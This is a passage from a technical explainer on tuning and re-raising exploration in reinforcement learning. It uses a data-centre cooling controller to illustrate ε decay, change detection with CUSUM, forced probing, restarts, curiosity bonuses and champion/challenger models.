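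Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 has logarithmic regret even when the gap is unknown. They have no such proof for a refined version, but in most of their experiments it performed about as well as the carefully tuned ε rule. This makes upper confidence bounds attractive when nobody can tune the schedule on the real system. Their drawback is that the bonus is largest for whatever the agent has tried least, which may be the weakest setting at full load.

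Familiarity can also mean that the agent's estimates have stopped moving. Michel Tokic proposed in 2010 that each state should have its own exploration rate, which the agent updates after every decision in that state:

new ε(s) = (1 − δ) × old ε(s) + δ × f

The number f lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the size of the latest change in the value estimate. With five settings, δ could be 1/5. If the estimates no longer change, ε(s) falls by a fifth at each visit, from 100% to about 1% after 20 visits. If a fan fails, the estimates move and the rate rises again, but the agent still does not notice a cleaned filter. Noisy rewards can also keep the estimates moving, and the rate high, when there is nothing left to learn.

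Counts are useful only if states recur. If the controller recorded the temperature to a hundredth of a degree and the load of every server, it might never meet the same state twice. Every count would then stay at 0 or 1, and a rate tied to the count would never fall. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the usual performance bound also guarantees nothing when there are too many states for the agent to visit them all.

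The common remedy is to count similar states together. *#Exploration* (2016) uses a hash function to assign each state one of a limited number of codes, then counts visits to each code. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead estimates pseudocounts, which behave like visit counts but remain meaningful when there are too many possible states to list. Some other methods measure novelty by a neural network's error in predicting what the agent observes. According to *Flipping Coins*, this error does not show how fast a bonus should shrink with repeated visits, and one such method deteriorated faster than pseudocounts when the environment became noisier.

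The engineers' bands of temperature, load and weather are a simple, hand-made hash function. The boundaries of the bands determine which conditions the controller treats as familiar. If one band covered loads from 90% to 100%, a controller that had made thousands of decisions at 90% load would also treat full load as well known.

### Decay by performance

Neither time nor familiarity shows whether the agent has learned to do its job. *RBED* (Maroti, 2019) lowers ε only when the latest reward reaches a threshold, and then raises the threshold. Maroti tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and scores up to 200 points per attempt. Each time the agent met the threshold, ε fell by 1/195 and the threshold rose by one point. Over 20 runs, RBED solved the task more reliably than exponential decay, which succeeded in only a few runs but was faster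 in those.

CartPole suits the method because the best possible score is known in advance. In the server room, a cold night would raise rewards, and so lower ε, even if the controller had learned nothing. Random choices also reduce the agent's average reward, which can keep it from reaching the threshold. In the earlier example of two actions worth 0.9 and 0.1, even an agent that knows the better action averages only 0.7 at ε = 0.5. If the threshold were an average of 0.75 over many decisions, the agent would hardly ever reach it, and ε would stay at 0.5.

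An agent can also forget some of what it learned while its reward stays high. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to pass through a narrow gap between cliffs. For five agents ε decayed exponentially, and for another five it fell only when the average reward reached a new best. Both groups ended with similar rewards, but the agents with exponential decay gradually lost the large differences between their value estimates for safe and dangerous moves near the gap, while the other group kept them. ε fell faster in the second group, so more randomness does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that the second group gained more useful experience near the cliffs. In a driving simulator, the performance-based schedule preserved the differences in three of four dangerous situations. Five runs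 per method are few, but the result is a reason not to judge a schedule by reward alone.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, leave the choice of ε to a second learning program. Before each episode, meaning one game from start to finish, a bandit picks a value of ε from a list. Its reward is the score of that game. The bandit gives each value a weight:

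weight = (1/2 + number of recent games with this ε that reached the recent average score) / (1 + number of recent games with this ε)

It then picks values with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose it recently used ε = 0.01 in nine games, six of which reached the average, and ε = 0.1 in nine games, two of which did. Their weights are 0.65 and 0.25. A third value that it has not used recently gets 0.5. The probabilities are therefore about 46%, 18% and 36%, so it soon retries values that it has stopped using.

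On Atari video games, the bandit usually chose high values of ε at first and lower ones later, on a schedule that differed from game to game. In the main test on 57 games, it also controlled two other aspects of behaviour, choosing among 60 combinations of settings. Its median score was 113% of human performance (±2 points), against 118% (±6) for a fixed setting that Schaul and colleagues describe as tuned. The bandit avoided the need for tuning but did not clearly improve the score. Its limited memory was important, since standard bandit methods that assume unchanging rewards, including one based on upper confidence bounds, sometimes did worse than picking settings at random. They committed too early to settings that were good only at the start.

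Schaul and colleagues wanted the bandit's reward to measure how much each game improved the agent, but settled for the game's score. That compromise would work badly in the server room, where an episode might be a day. A day with more random choices wastes energy immediately, while the benefit of any discovery comes on later days. The bandit would therefore tend to favour the lowest ε on its list, even after a technician had cleaned the filter.

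For the cooling controller, the best combination is heavy exploration in a simulator, followed by a low rate in the real room that falls as visits to each band accumulate. The engineers should also set a minimum rate, such as 1%, so that exploration never ends. At 1%, the controller makes about 1.4 random choices a day, and regret no longer grows logarithmically. Spread over 500 states, those choices would retry setting 2 in an average state only once in nearly five years. Slower schedules, such as the cube-root decay in the open-source library Vowpal Wabbit, delay this problem, while forced probing addresses it directly by trying apparently inferior actions on a fixed timetable.

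### Recording the probability of every choice

Whatever the schedule, the controller should store four things for each decision: the state, the chosen setting, the reward, and the probability with which it chose that setting. Engineers cannot easily reconstruct the probability later, because ε and the estimates keep changing. With it, they can estimate how a different policy would have performed without running that policy. The technique is inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the recorded probability:

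estimated average reward = (1/N) × sum over all N decisions of (π/p) × reward

p is the recorded probability of the chosen setting, and π is the probability that the new policy would choose it in the same state. A decision that was unlikely at the time gets more weight because it represents many similar occasions on which the controller chose something else.

Suppose the log contains 500 decisions at night and 500 by day, all made with ε = 0.1. The controller favours setting 2 at night and setting 3 by day. The engineers want to know how well the controller would do if it always used setting 2.

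| | Probability of setting 2 | Times chosen | Average reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.92 | 460 | 0.9 | 460 × 0.9/0.92 = 450 |
| Day | 0.02 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 × 0.3/0.02 = 150 |

The plain average over the 470 decisions with setting 2 is 0.89, which is far too high because nearly all of them come from the night. The weighted estimate is (450 + 150)/1,000 = 0.6, which is correct because setting 2 earns 0.9 in the night half of the decisions and 0.3 in the other half.

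The estimate depends heavily on ten daytime decisions, each of which counts 50 times. If there had happened to be 13 such decisions with the same average reward, the estimate would have been about 0.65. At ε = 0.5% each would count 1,000 times, and at ε = 0 there would be no such decisions. A lower exploration rate therefore makes alternatives harder to evaluate as well as to discover. The problem is worse with UCB1, because it chooses without randomness and so gives every action a probability of 0 or 1.

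This simple formula also leaves out how one setting affects the temperature ten minutes later. To evaluate a whole hour under a new policy, the engineers would have to multiply the weights of six successive decisions. If each weight were 50, their product would exceed 15 billion, and no realistic log would be long enough. The method is better suited to small changes whose effects appear quickly.

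The log must record the probability of each choice after any safety rule takes effect. If the engineers block the weakest setting at full load, the agent chooses randomly among the other four, and at ε = 0.1 each setting other than the favourite has a probability of 0.025 instead of 0.02. The blocked setting has a probability of zero, so the log cannot show how it would have performed at full load.

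## Detecting that the agent is stuck or the world has changed

Suppose the cooling controller's average reward has stayed at 0.8 for three months. The controller may have found the best settings, or it may have overlooked better ones. The room may have changed in a way the average doesn't show, or the reward may be wrong. The engineers need to know which of these is true before they raise the exploration rate.

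### Four explanations for a flat reward curve

| Condition | Example | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor local optimum | The controller uses setting 3, although setting 2 was always better | Other behaviour earns more, and repeated trials of any one setting agree with older ones |
| Changed environment | A technician has cleaned the filter | The same setting in the same state now gives different results |
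| Faulty reward signal | The energy meter is stuck at one value | A separate instrument disagrees with the reward |
| Performance already as good as possible | Setting 3 is the best choice for this load | Enough recent trials of the alternatives earn no more, and neither does a newly trained agent |

More exploration can help when the controller is stuck in a poor local optimum or its environment has changed. If the reward is faulty, exploring more gives the controller more wrong data, and if the policy is already optimal, exploring more wastes energy.

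A poor local optimum is behaviour that looks better than any small variation on it, although something quite different would be better. It is hard to distinguish from optimal performance because single trials can be misleading. In Sutton and Barto's maze, no single random move revealed the shortcut. The engineers could train a second controller from scratch in an up-to-date simulator and compare the two. If the new controller does better, the old one is stuck. The old one may still be stuck if the new one does no better, because both may have missed the same improvement.

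The engineers can check the reward against the electricity bill and a second thermometer. They should also record every change to the reward formula, because a higher price for evening power would lower the reward even if the room responded exactly as before.

### Signs in the agent's own records

The simplest detector measures behaviour that the designer knows is unproductive, such as the time a simulated Moon lander spends hovering. For the controller, the engineers could count how often it raises the cooling and lowers it again within an hour, and set an alarm to go off at 20 times a day. This kind of detector is easy to understand, but it catches only the failures that someone anticipated.

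A drop in reward is a more general sign. The engineers can compare last week's average with the previous month's, but only for similar weather and loads, because otherwise every hot week will look like a fault.

A third sign is rising prediction error. The agent predicts the next reward or state and measures how far off it was. Reactive Exploration, for example, uses prediction error to increase exploration after a change. For rewards, the expected squared error has two parts:

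expected squared error = variance of the noise + (true average − predicted average)²

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a change of 0.1 in the true average raises the expected squared error only from 0.09 (the noise variance) to 0.10. With normally distributed noise, the engineers would need roughly 1,700 trials to detect that increase reliably. If they averaged the signed errors instead, they would need about 95.

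Noise also causes false alarms. If the servers' load fluctuates because users come and go at random, it stays unpredictable however long the agent learns, and a detector that treats every large error as novelty keeps raising alarms. Comparing the error with its usual level in the same state prevents this as long as the noise is constant. If the noise itself grows, the engineers can train the prediction model on the new data and check whether the error falls, which it will do only if there is something to learn.

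### CUSUM, a sequential change test

A sequential test updates its evidence after every observation. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, apply it to an agent's rewards. They let the agent learn, then measure the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of its rewards over a baseline period. To detect a fall, they start W at zero and update it after each reward R:

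new W = min(0, old W + R − μ₀ + η × σ₀)

The test signals a change when W is further from zero than a threshold A. A mirror-image formula detects a rise. The number η sets how large a change the test tolerates. While rewards are normal, the term η × σ₀ keeps pushing W back towards zero.

Suppose the controller's rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the engineers choose η = 0.5 and A = 1.8, which is six standard deviations. If a fan fails and the average reward falls to 0.5, each decision moves W by −0.3 + 0.15 = −0.15 on average, so the alarm comes after about 12 decisions, or two hours. If the average fell only to 0.7, W would still tend back towards zero, and only a chance run of low rewards would trigger the alarm.

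A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. For independent, normally distributed rewards, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 18 days at six standard deviations and one about every 133 days at eight. Raising the threshold from six to eight delays detection by only four more decisions. Real rewards are not independent, because one hot afternoon lowers dozens of them in a row. The engineers should therefore subtract the expected reward for each state first, and set the threshold by running the test on records from months without faults.

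An alarm can also control the exploration rate directly. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) resets ε whenever the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, detects a change. In the same experiments, ordinary Q-learning with a single decay schedule kept following an obsolete policy, and its performance collapsed.

### Changes that the agent's own data cannot show

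How soon a test detects a change depends on what the agent is doing. Chen and colleagues simulated a warehouse that holds up to five items. When demand is low, the most profitable policy is to keep little stock. If demand then rises, the warehouse sells out, and its records don't show how many more it could have sold. When average demand rose from two items a day to four, the CUSUM test took 175 days to detect the change under the learned policy. It took 19 days when the warehouse was always full, and false alarms were no more common.

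Keeping the warehouse full is expensive, so Chen and colleagues added a second, lower threshold. When W passes it, the agent switches to the policy that reveals changes fastest. It switches back if W falls again, and declares a change if W passes the higher threshold. In a test where demand fell from 4 to 1.8, this cut the average detection delay from 227 days to 145. The reward after the change rose from 185 to 264, compared with 424 for an agent informed of the change immediately.

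Their theory also explains why a greedy agent can miss an improvement altogether. If the designer knows the old and new models of the environment, the delay of the best test is approximately:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / I

I is the average, over the observations after the change, of ln(probability under the new model / probability under the old model). Suppose only setting 2 has changed, and the controller never uses setting 2. Each observation then has the same probability under both models, so every logarithm is 0, I is 0 and the delay is infinite. No test can detect the cleaned filter from such data. The two-threshold method doesn't help either, because W never passes the lower threshold.

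### Forced probing in Detection Augmented Learning

The remedy is to try such actions on a timetable. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, combine forced probing with a change test and an ordinary bandit algorithm. Their method, DAL, works in cycles:

1. The designer chooses a set of actions to probe, so that any relevant change alters the average reward of at least one of them.
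2. At the start of each cycle, the agent takes each of these actions once and adds the reward to that action's history.
3. The bandit algorithm makes all the other decisions in the cycle.
4. After each probe, the agent tests the updated history for a change. If the test raises an alarm, the agent restarts: it discards everything it has learned, clears the histories and begins a new cycle.

The probing frequency α is the share of decisions spent on probes. If there is only one state, DAL sets it to:

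α = √(k × M) / (2 × √T × (ln T)²)

M is the number of probed actions, T is the total number of decisions, and k is one more than the number of restarts so far. A cycle lasts M/α decisions. The agent probes more often after each change it detects.

One of DAL's tests, the generalised likelihood ratio test, divides an action's history of n rewards at every possible point into i earlier and n − i later ones. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, it calculates for each division:

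G = [i × (n − i)/n] × (difference between the two averages)² / (2σ²)

The agent restarts if any G reaches ln(n^1.5 × √T). Suppose setting 2's average reward rises by 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the controller had tried the setting 2,000 times before the change. With T = 50,000, the controller needs about 370 more trials of that setting before the test detects the change. Larger changes are much easier to detect because G grows with the square of the difference.

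Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, DAL's regret is at most that of a learner that restarts at exactly the right times, plus a term for probing that grows with the square root of T. The proof assumes that the environment stays constant between abrupt changes, that each change is large enough to be detectable in some probed action, and that changes are far enough apart for the agent to collect the samples it needs.

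This last assumption is very demanding. Several of the experiments used ten probed actions and 50,000 decisions, for which the formula gives a cycle of about 165,000 decisions. The agent would probe each of the ten actions once and, unless an alarm started a new cycle, never again. In the experiments with a finite set of actions, the researchers therefore also tested the rewards from the bandit algorithm's own choices, which provided much of their evidence. They report that this often detects changes sooner, but the theorem covers only the version that tests probes alone.

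In simulations of nine kinds of bandit problem, DAL had lower regret than the competing methods, with about 9, 76 or 660 changes per run. On nine real datasets it was best or roughly level with the best. With slow drift it beat a method that gives recent data more weight, but with faster drift that method did better in two of three problems. These results probably owe much to the test and the restarts, because probes were so rare. They are therefore weaker evidence that DAL would find an improvement in an abandoned action.

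In a separate experiment, the agent relied on probes alone to detect changes. Over 50,000 decisions, it detected an average of 5.1 of 9.3 changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 decisions for those detected. When it directed extra probes to actions whose histories already showed signs of change, it detected 6.3, and the mean delay fell to 1,030 decisions. Delays this short would be impossible at the formula's rate, so the agent presumably probed more often in this experiment. For the controller, a delay of 1,624 decisions would be 11 days, and it would still miss nearly half of the changes.

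*Diminishing Exploration* (2024) instead makes probes rarer the longer the agent goes without an alarm and frequent again after each detected change, so the designer doesn't need to know how many changes to expect. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) applies the same idea to problems where an action's condition can change even while the agent isn't using that action.

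### DARLING: probing when actions have lasting effects

In the server room, a setting affects later temperatures as well as the next reward. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends forced probing to such problems, dividing them into episodes of fixed length. At regular intervals, the agent chooses every action at random for a whole episode. It uses the data from these episodes only to detect changes.

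DARLING keeps two kinds of history for each combination of state, action and step in the episode. One records the rewards, and the other records, for each possible next state, a 1 if the agent arrived there and a 0 if it didn't. If a test on any history raises an alarm, the agent restarts at the end of the episode. The two kinds of history could also help engineers diagnose what changed. If only the rewards have changed, they should suspect the reward signal or a new goal before they suspect a change in the agent's surroundings.

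The guarantee requires that changes be far enough apart and that random behaviour reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. Under these conditions, DARLING's regret matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound that the researchers prove for any algorithm when the states and actions fit in a table. They also report an error in the regret proof for an earlier method, MASTER, and calculate that its detector would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes to raise an alarm even in their simplest experiments.

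Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated problems with 50,000 episodes each, and it earned the most reward whenever the environment changed abruptly. Most of these experiments violated the theorem's conditions, so the method seems to work under broader conditions than the theorem assumes.

In the real server room, this form of probing would be unacceptable. Suppose an episode is a day of 144 decisions, the controller has 500 states and five settings, and the engineers plan for one year. Under DARLING's formula, the controller would choose all its settings at random every third day, and on each of those days it would choose the weakest setting about 29 times. The condition on states also fails, because no choice of settings can produce a heatwave in January.

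### Deciding whether a restart is worthwhile

Even after a real change, a restart may cost more than it gains. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision on the agent's total reward over a window of W episodes. The agent sets W to the time it took to learn at first, which it judges by when its preferred actions stop changing. It then compares three totals: L, earned in the first window while it was learning; B, the best window so far; and C, the latest window. If m windows remain before the end of the run, the agent restarts when:

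C × m < L + B × (m − 1)

The left side is the expected reward without a restart. The right side is the expected reward with one, assuming the agent relearns for one window and then returns to its best past performance. When C is below B, the condition is equivalent to m > (B − L)/(B − C).

Suppose a window is ten days and the controller's average reward per decision was 0.5 while learning, 0.8 at its best and 0.75 now. Then (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.75) = 6 windows, so a restart is worthwhile only if more than 60 days remain.

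Nonaka and colleagues combined this rule with partial restarts, which keep some of what the agent has learned, and compared the combination with RestartQ-UCB, which restarts on a fixed schedule. The combination reduced regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 45% in a difficult exploration task with abrupt changes. These percentages don't separate the effect of better timing from the effect of partial restarts, but adaptive timing alone also did better than the fixed schedule in the exploration task. The agent on the fixed schedule often restarted when it was already earning the maximum reward. Each result comes from only five runs.

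Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would miss a change that does not lower the agent's rate of reward. With the cleaned filter, C stays equal to B and the controller never restarts. A scheduled restart would eventually find the improvement, because it makes the controller explore again regardless of its reward. They suggest combining adaptive restarts with widely spaced scheduled ones. Seasons could also cause needless restarts under the rule, because a mild spring could set a value of B that no summer can match.

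### How long the controller would take to notice

Suppose setting 3 earns 0.80 and setting 2 earned 0.75 with the clogged filter. After the cleaning, setting 2 earns 0.85. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the controller already knows the old average accurately. For a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change, the required number of trials is:

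(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.3/0.1)² ≈ 95

| How the controller tries setting 2 | Trials per day | Time to collect 95 trials |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ε = 0.5% | 0.144 | about 660 days |
| At random, ε = 5% | 1.44 | about 66 days |
| One forced probe every four hours | 6 | about 16 days |

After 660 days, the filter would probably be clogged again. Forced probing is faster than random choice at a similar exploration rate because the controller doesn't spread its trials over all five settings. Six probes a day lose only 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 while setting 2 is worse, compared with 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 for each day the controller stays with setting 3 once setting 2 is better.

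These figures assume that the engineers can pool trials from all states. If the improvement appeared in only one of 500 equally common states, random trials at ε = 0.5% would take about 900 years to reveal it. They also assume a single test at a time fixed in advance. If the engineers tested after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, the false alarm rate would be much higher than 5%. DAL's test allows for continuous checking, which is why it needs about 370 trials here instead of 95. At six probes a day, those trials would take about two months.

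Testing many histories also produces more false alarms. With four unused settings and a separate 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 500 states and four unused settings in each, the expected number is about 100 per round of tests. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) describes an algorithm that limits the damage. For each state and action, it checks how far back the older data are still consistent with the new data, and drops only the data from before that point. After a false alarm, the agent therefore loses some of the data behind one estimate instead of everything it has learned.

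The engineers should run CUSUM on the rewards to catch failures. They should also probe setting 2 every four hours, but only at loads where they know it is safe. After an alarm, they should first check the instruments and run a few extra probes, because a restart in the real room would bring back heavy random exploration. They should also ask technicians to record every filter change in the maintenance log, so that they learn about the clean filter the same day without any exploratory actions.

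## Raising exploration again: how much and for how long

Once an alarm has gone off and the engineers have ruled out a faulty meter, they have to decide how much the controller should explore. They could set ε back to 1, as if the controller were new, or raise it only part of the way. They could reward the controller for seeking out whatever has changed, or train new models alongside the old one and switch to a new one if it performs better. They could also set a permanent minimum for ε. These approaches differ in how many exploratory actions the controller takes, where it takes them and what makes it stop.

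### How many random choices a rise provides

If ε jumps to a peak and then decays exponentially, the controller makes approximately this many random choices before ε is back at its minimum:

random choices ≈ (ε_peak − ε_min) / (1 − factor)

The engineers can compare this number with what they need. According to the earlier estimate, the controller needs about 95 trials of a setting to detect a difference of 0.1 in its average reward. Each of the five settings gets about one in five random choices, so the controller needs about 475 random choices to try every setting 95 times.

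| Rise | Random choices | Trials of each setting | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ε = 1, then decay by a factor of 0.999 | 990 | 198 | 32 days |
| To ε = 0.25, then decay by a factor of 0.999 | 240 | 48 | 22 days |
| To ε = 0.2, held constant | 475 | 95 | 16.5 days |
| To ε = 1, held constant | 475 | 95 | 3.3 days |

The full reset in the first row explores about twice as much as necessary. The partial rise in the second row explores only half as much as necessary, although it lasts more than two-thirds as long.

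The bursts in the last two rows provide the same number of trials. In a bandit problem their random choices also lose the same total on average, because the average loss from a random choice doesn't depend on when it happens. But at ε = 0.2 the controller makes another 1,900 decisions with its outdated policy while it collects those trials. If each of these decisions loses 0.05, the slower burst loses an extra 95.

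In a real server room, a lower exploration rate for longer is a better choice than the short, intense bursts this calculation favours. The calculation leaves out the heat that carries over from one decision to the next. Three days of purely random settings would take the room to temperatures it never reaches in normal operation. Much of the data would describe those conditions, and a run of weak cooling settings could damage the servers.

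### Full resets in Lunar Lander

Wang and Vinel call the full reset exploration reannealing. The name comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random moves at a high "temperature", gradually lowers the temperature, and in some versions raises it again to escape a poor solution. They tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which an agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. At each step the agent receives eight numbers that describe the lander and chooses one of four actions. It gains 100 points for landing, more if it lands on the pad, and loses 100 for crashing. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

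The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the values of actions. With little exploration, it soon learned to hover above the ground without landing. If it hovers until time runs out, it gets neither the final reward nor the penalty for crashing, so it has little evidence that hovering is a poor choice. The stored experience it trains on also fills up with hovering. Lowering ε slowly over half of the training did not solve the problem.

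Wang and Vinel therefore added a counter that starts at zero. Each episode that runs out of time adds one to the counter, and each episode that ends earlier halves it, rounding down. When the counter reaches ten, it returns to zero, and ε goes back to 1 and decays again to 0.01. Because of the halving, the agent has to hover almost all the time to trigger a reset. If it hovered in five episodes out of every six, the counter would never get past nine.

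Wang and Vinel trained the agent for 10,000 episodes with and without resets, using two decay factors. Without resets, the agent needed fewer than 4,000 episodes to average more than 100 points with a factor of 0.99, and more than 7,000 with a factor of 0.985. It never reached an average of 200, which corresponds to a smooth landing in the right place, with either factor. With resets, the average rose as high as 200. Resets were more frequent under the faster decay (0.985), and under the slower decay they stopped after about episode 4,500. Wang and Vinel suggest that resets can make up for a badly chosen decay schedule.

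The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated task, and the researchers designed the counter for a failure they had already seen. They plotted individual runs because averaging over many runs would have hidden when ε was reset. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was luck.

After each reset, the average score dropped steeply. When ε is multiplied by 0.99 after each episode, it takes about 460 episodes to fall from 1 to 0.01, and the agent makes as many random choices in that time as in 99 entirely random episodes. Wang and Vinel argue that these drops in score do not mean the agent has become worse. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns the values of greedy behaviour even while the agent behaves differently. The greedy policy has hardly changed just after a reset, so the agent could still do as well as before if it acted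 greedily.

This is a good defence in a simulator, where developers can ignore training scores and test the greedy policy later. It fails once the agent is acting in the world, because the servers' temperature depends on the settings the controller actually chooses, however accurate its value estimates are.

Wang and Vinel also state that regret still grows only logarithmically if the number of resets is finite. This is plausible for the 1/n schedule of Auer and colleagues, since a fixed number of resets adds only a limited amount of regret. But in the experiment ε levelled off at 0.01, and regret grows linearly at any constant exploration rate. The number of resets would also keep growing in an environment that keeps changing.

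*Re-exploration of ε-greedy in deep reinforcement learning* (Muhamad Amin and Othman, 2021) instead repeats a schedule of falling ε after a set number of episodes, so the method needs no detector. If the cooling controller repeated its 32-day schedule every 180 days and kept ε at 1% in between, it would make as many random choices as it would with ε fixed at 4.6%.

*When to Explore* (Captari, 2024) keeps the average exploration rate near a target and changes only when the agent explores. The agent starts exploring when its recent rewards differ from what it predicted or when it is in a rarely visited group of states, and it continues for a random number of steps. The threshold for starting adapts to recent values of these signals. If they stayed high after the environment changed, the threshold would automatically rise until exploration returned to its usual rate. Captari reports faster learning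 than with traditional methods on a range of Atari games. The rules of those games do not change, so the result does not show how well the method recovers from change.

### A bonus for whatever has changed

A higher ε spreads random choices over everything, including what the agent still predicts correctly. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, instead pay the agent a bonus for surprises. The agent learns to predict its next observation and its next reward, and it trains its policy on a combined reward:

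combined reward = α × (error in predicting the observation) + β × ½ × (predicted reward − actual reward)² + (1 − α − β) × actual reward

After a change, the predictions fail in the affected places and the agent earns a bonus there. As the prediction models learn the new conditions, the errors shrink and the bonus fades, so nobody has to decide how long the extra exploration should last.

Random noise would keep earning this bonus, so Steinparz and colleagues use an existing design, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. It compresses each observation and trains a second model to infer, from two successive compressed observations, which action the agent took. The compression therefore tends to keep features that help identify the action and drop random ones. Steinparz and colleagues say this only partially solves the problem.

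Their main test environment, Jelly Bean World, is a large grid of which the agent sees only the part around it. Green items earn 1 point and red items cost 1 point, and both are equally common. In runs of two million steps, the researchers made several kinds of change:

| What changed | How it changed |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Green and red swapped values, abruptly or gradually, over intervals of 100,000 or one million steps |
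| Orientation | The agent's view turned by 90 degrees every 500,000 steps |
| Colours | The items and the background changed colour every 500,000 steps |

The study compared DQN with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that learns from recent experience and limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO coped well when the rewards changed gradually over a million steps and did worst when they flipped every 100,000 steps. DQN failed under every kind of reward change.

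One cause was DQN's replay buffer, the store of past experience from which it draws training examples. The buffer held one million steps, so when the rewards flipped after a million steps, it was full of examples in which green was good. After another 100,000 steps, 90% of its contents were still out of date. The other cause was the low exploration rate, ε, which had fallen from 1 to 0.05 over the first tenth of the run and stayed there.

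DQN recovered from the abrupt flip when the researchers shortened the buffer to 100,000 or 5,000 steps and repeated the whole ε schedule at the moment of the change. To do this they had to know when the change would happen, and a real operator usually doesn't. They also found that a buffer can be too short, and that the best length depends on how often the environment changes. Choosing actions by softmax did not help, because the value estimates were so close together that the agent acted almost at random.

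The cooling controller has the same problem with old data if it stores plain averages. Suppose it tried setting 2 about 2,000 times with the clogged filter and got an average reward of 0.75. After the cleaning, a burst of exploration adds 95 trials with an average of 0.85. The overall average rises only to 0.755, so the controller still ranks setting 3 higher, at 0.80. Setting 2 would need about 2,000 trials after the cleaning to catch up. With a constant step size of 0.01, its estimate would pass 0.80 after about 70 trials on average. A burst of exploration therefore does little good unless the agent also gives less weight to old data.

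Plain PPO's performance collapsed when the colours changed but recovered at once when the old ones returned, so it had not forgotten its earlier policy. With the curiosity bonus, PPO also adapted to the new colours. Steinparz and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁸ for the advantage over plain PPO under both colour changes and rotation. These overstate the evidence, because the test compared many successive averages, which are not independent, from only five runs per method. The improvement under colour changes is still striking, since plain PPO failed completely there.

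A similar pattern appeared in a version of CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The pole became twice as long, the cart became twice as heavy, and left and right swapped. PPO recovered from these changes only with the bonus.

The bonus needs careful tuning, because the agent doesn't explore if it is too small and does nothing else if it is too large. For the colour changes, Steinparz and colleagues set α to 0.85, which left the actual reward a weight of 0.15. In CartPole, they set α and β to 0.15 each, which left it a weight of 0.7. In the server room, a fan failure that lowered the reward from a predicted 0.8 to 0.5 would give a squared-error term of 0.045. At β = 0.15, that term would add less than 0.01, far too little to affect the controller's choices.

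A larger bonus would also give the controller extra reward for causing overheating, because overheating is surprising too. It would not help the controller discover that the filter has been cleaned, because setting 3 still works as predicted.

### Fresh models alongside the old one

Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source library with the cube-root decay, can also raise exploration again without a separate detector. Bassman (2023), in *Epsilon Decay (Nonstationary Exploration)*, describes how it runs several models side by side. One model, the champion, makes the decisions. The others, called challengers, learn from the same stream of examples but started later. Each model's exploration rate depends on the number of examples n it has processed:

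ε = n^(−1/3)

If the champion has processed E examples and there are N models, challenger i may process at most E^(i/N). When a challenger exceeds its limit, the library removes it, moves the younger challengers up one place and starts a new model at the bottom. With five models and a champion at 1,000 examples, the counts could be 2, 11, 55, 252 and 1,000. The fourth model is over its limit of 251, so the counts become 0, 2, 11, 55 and 1,000.

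| Model | Most examples when E = 1,000 | ε at that count | Most examples after a year of cooling decisions (E = 52,560) | ε at that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger 1 | 3 | 0.69 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Challenger 2 | 16 | 0.40 | 77 | 0.24 |
| Challenger 3 | 63 | 0.25 | 680 | 0.11 |
| Challenger 4 | 251 | 0.16 | 5,978 | 0.06 |
| Champion | 1,000 | 0.10 | 52,560 | 0.03 |

After each example, the library compares the champion with each challenger by estimating a range of plausible performance for both over the same period. A challenger takes over if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of the champion's. The library then discards the old champion and any older challengers, and the new champion keeps its own exploration rate. If the model with 63 examples takes over at E = 1,000, ε rises from 0.10 to 0.25, a much smaller rise than a full reset would cause. It returns to 0.10 after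 another 937 examples, or about six and a half days of cooling decisions, during which the controller makes about 126 random choices.

Exploration also tends to rise more after a larger change. For simple averages with a noise of 0.3, two 95% ranges based on 77 decisions separate only if the models differ by about 0.13. With 680 decisions, a difference of 0.05 is enough. A large change can therefore bring a young model with a high ε to the top, while after a small change the model that takes over has to be older and so has a lower ε. Vowpal Wabbit's ranges are wider because they stay valid under continuous checking, so real takeovers would need larger differences or more data.

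The design also deals with the problem of old data, since a model started after the change has no data from before it. After a fan failure, a challenger could learn how the room now behaves without first correcting averages built from a year of old data. But challengers learn only from the outcomes of the champion's choices. After a year, the champion's ε is 2.7%, so it picks setting 2 at random less than once a day. A challenger with 680 examples would have data from about four trials of that setting, far too few to detect the effect of the cleaned filter.

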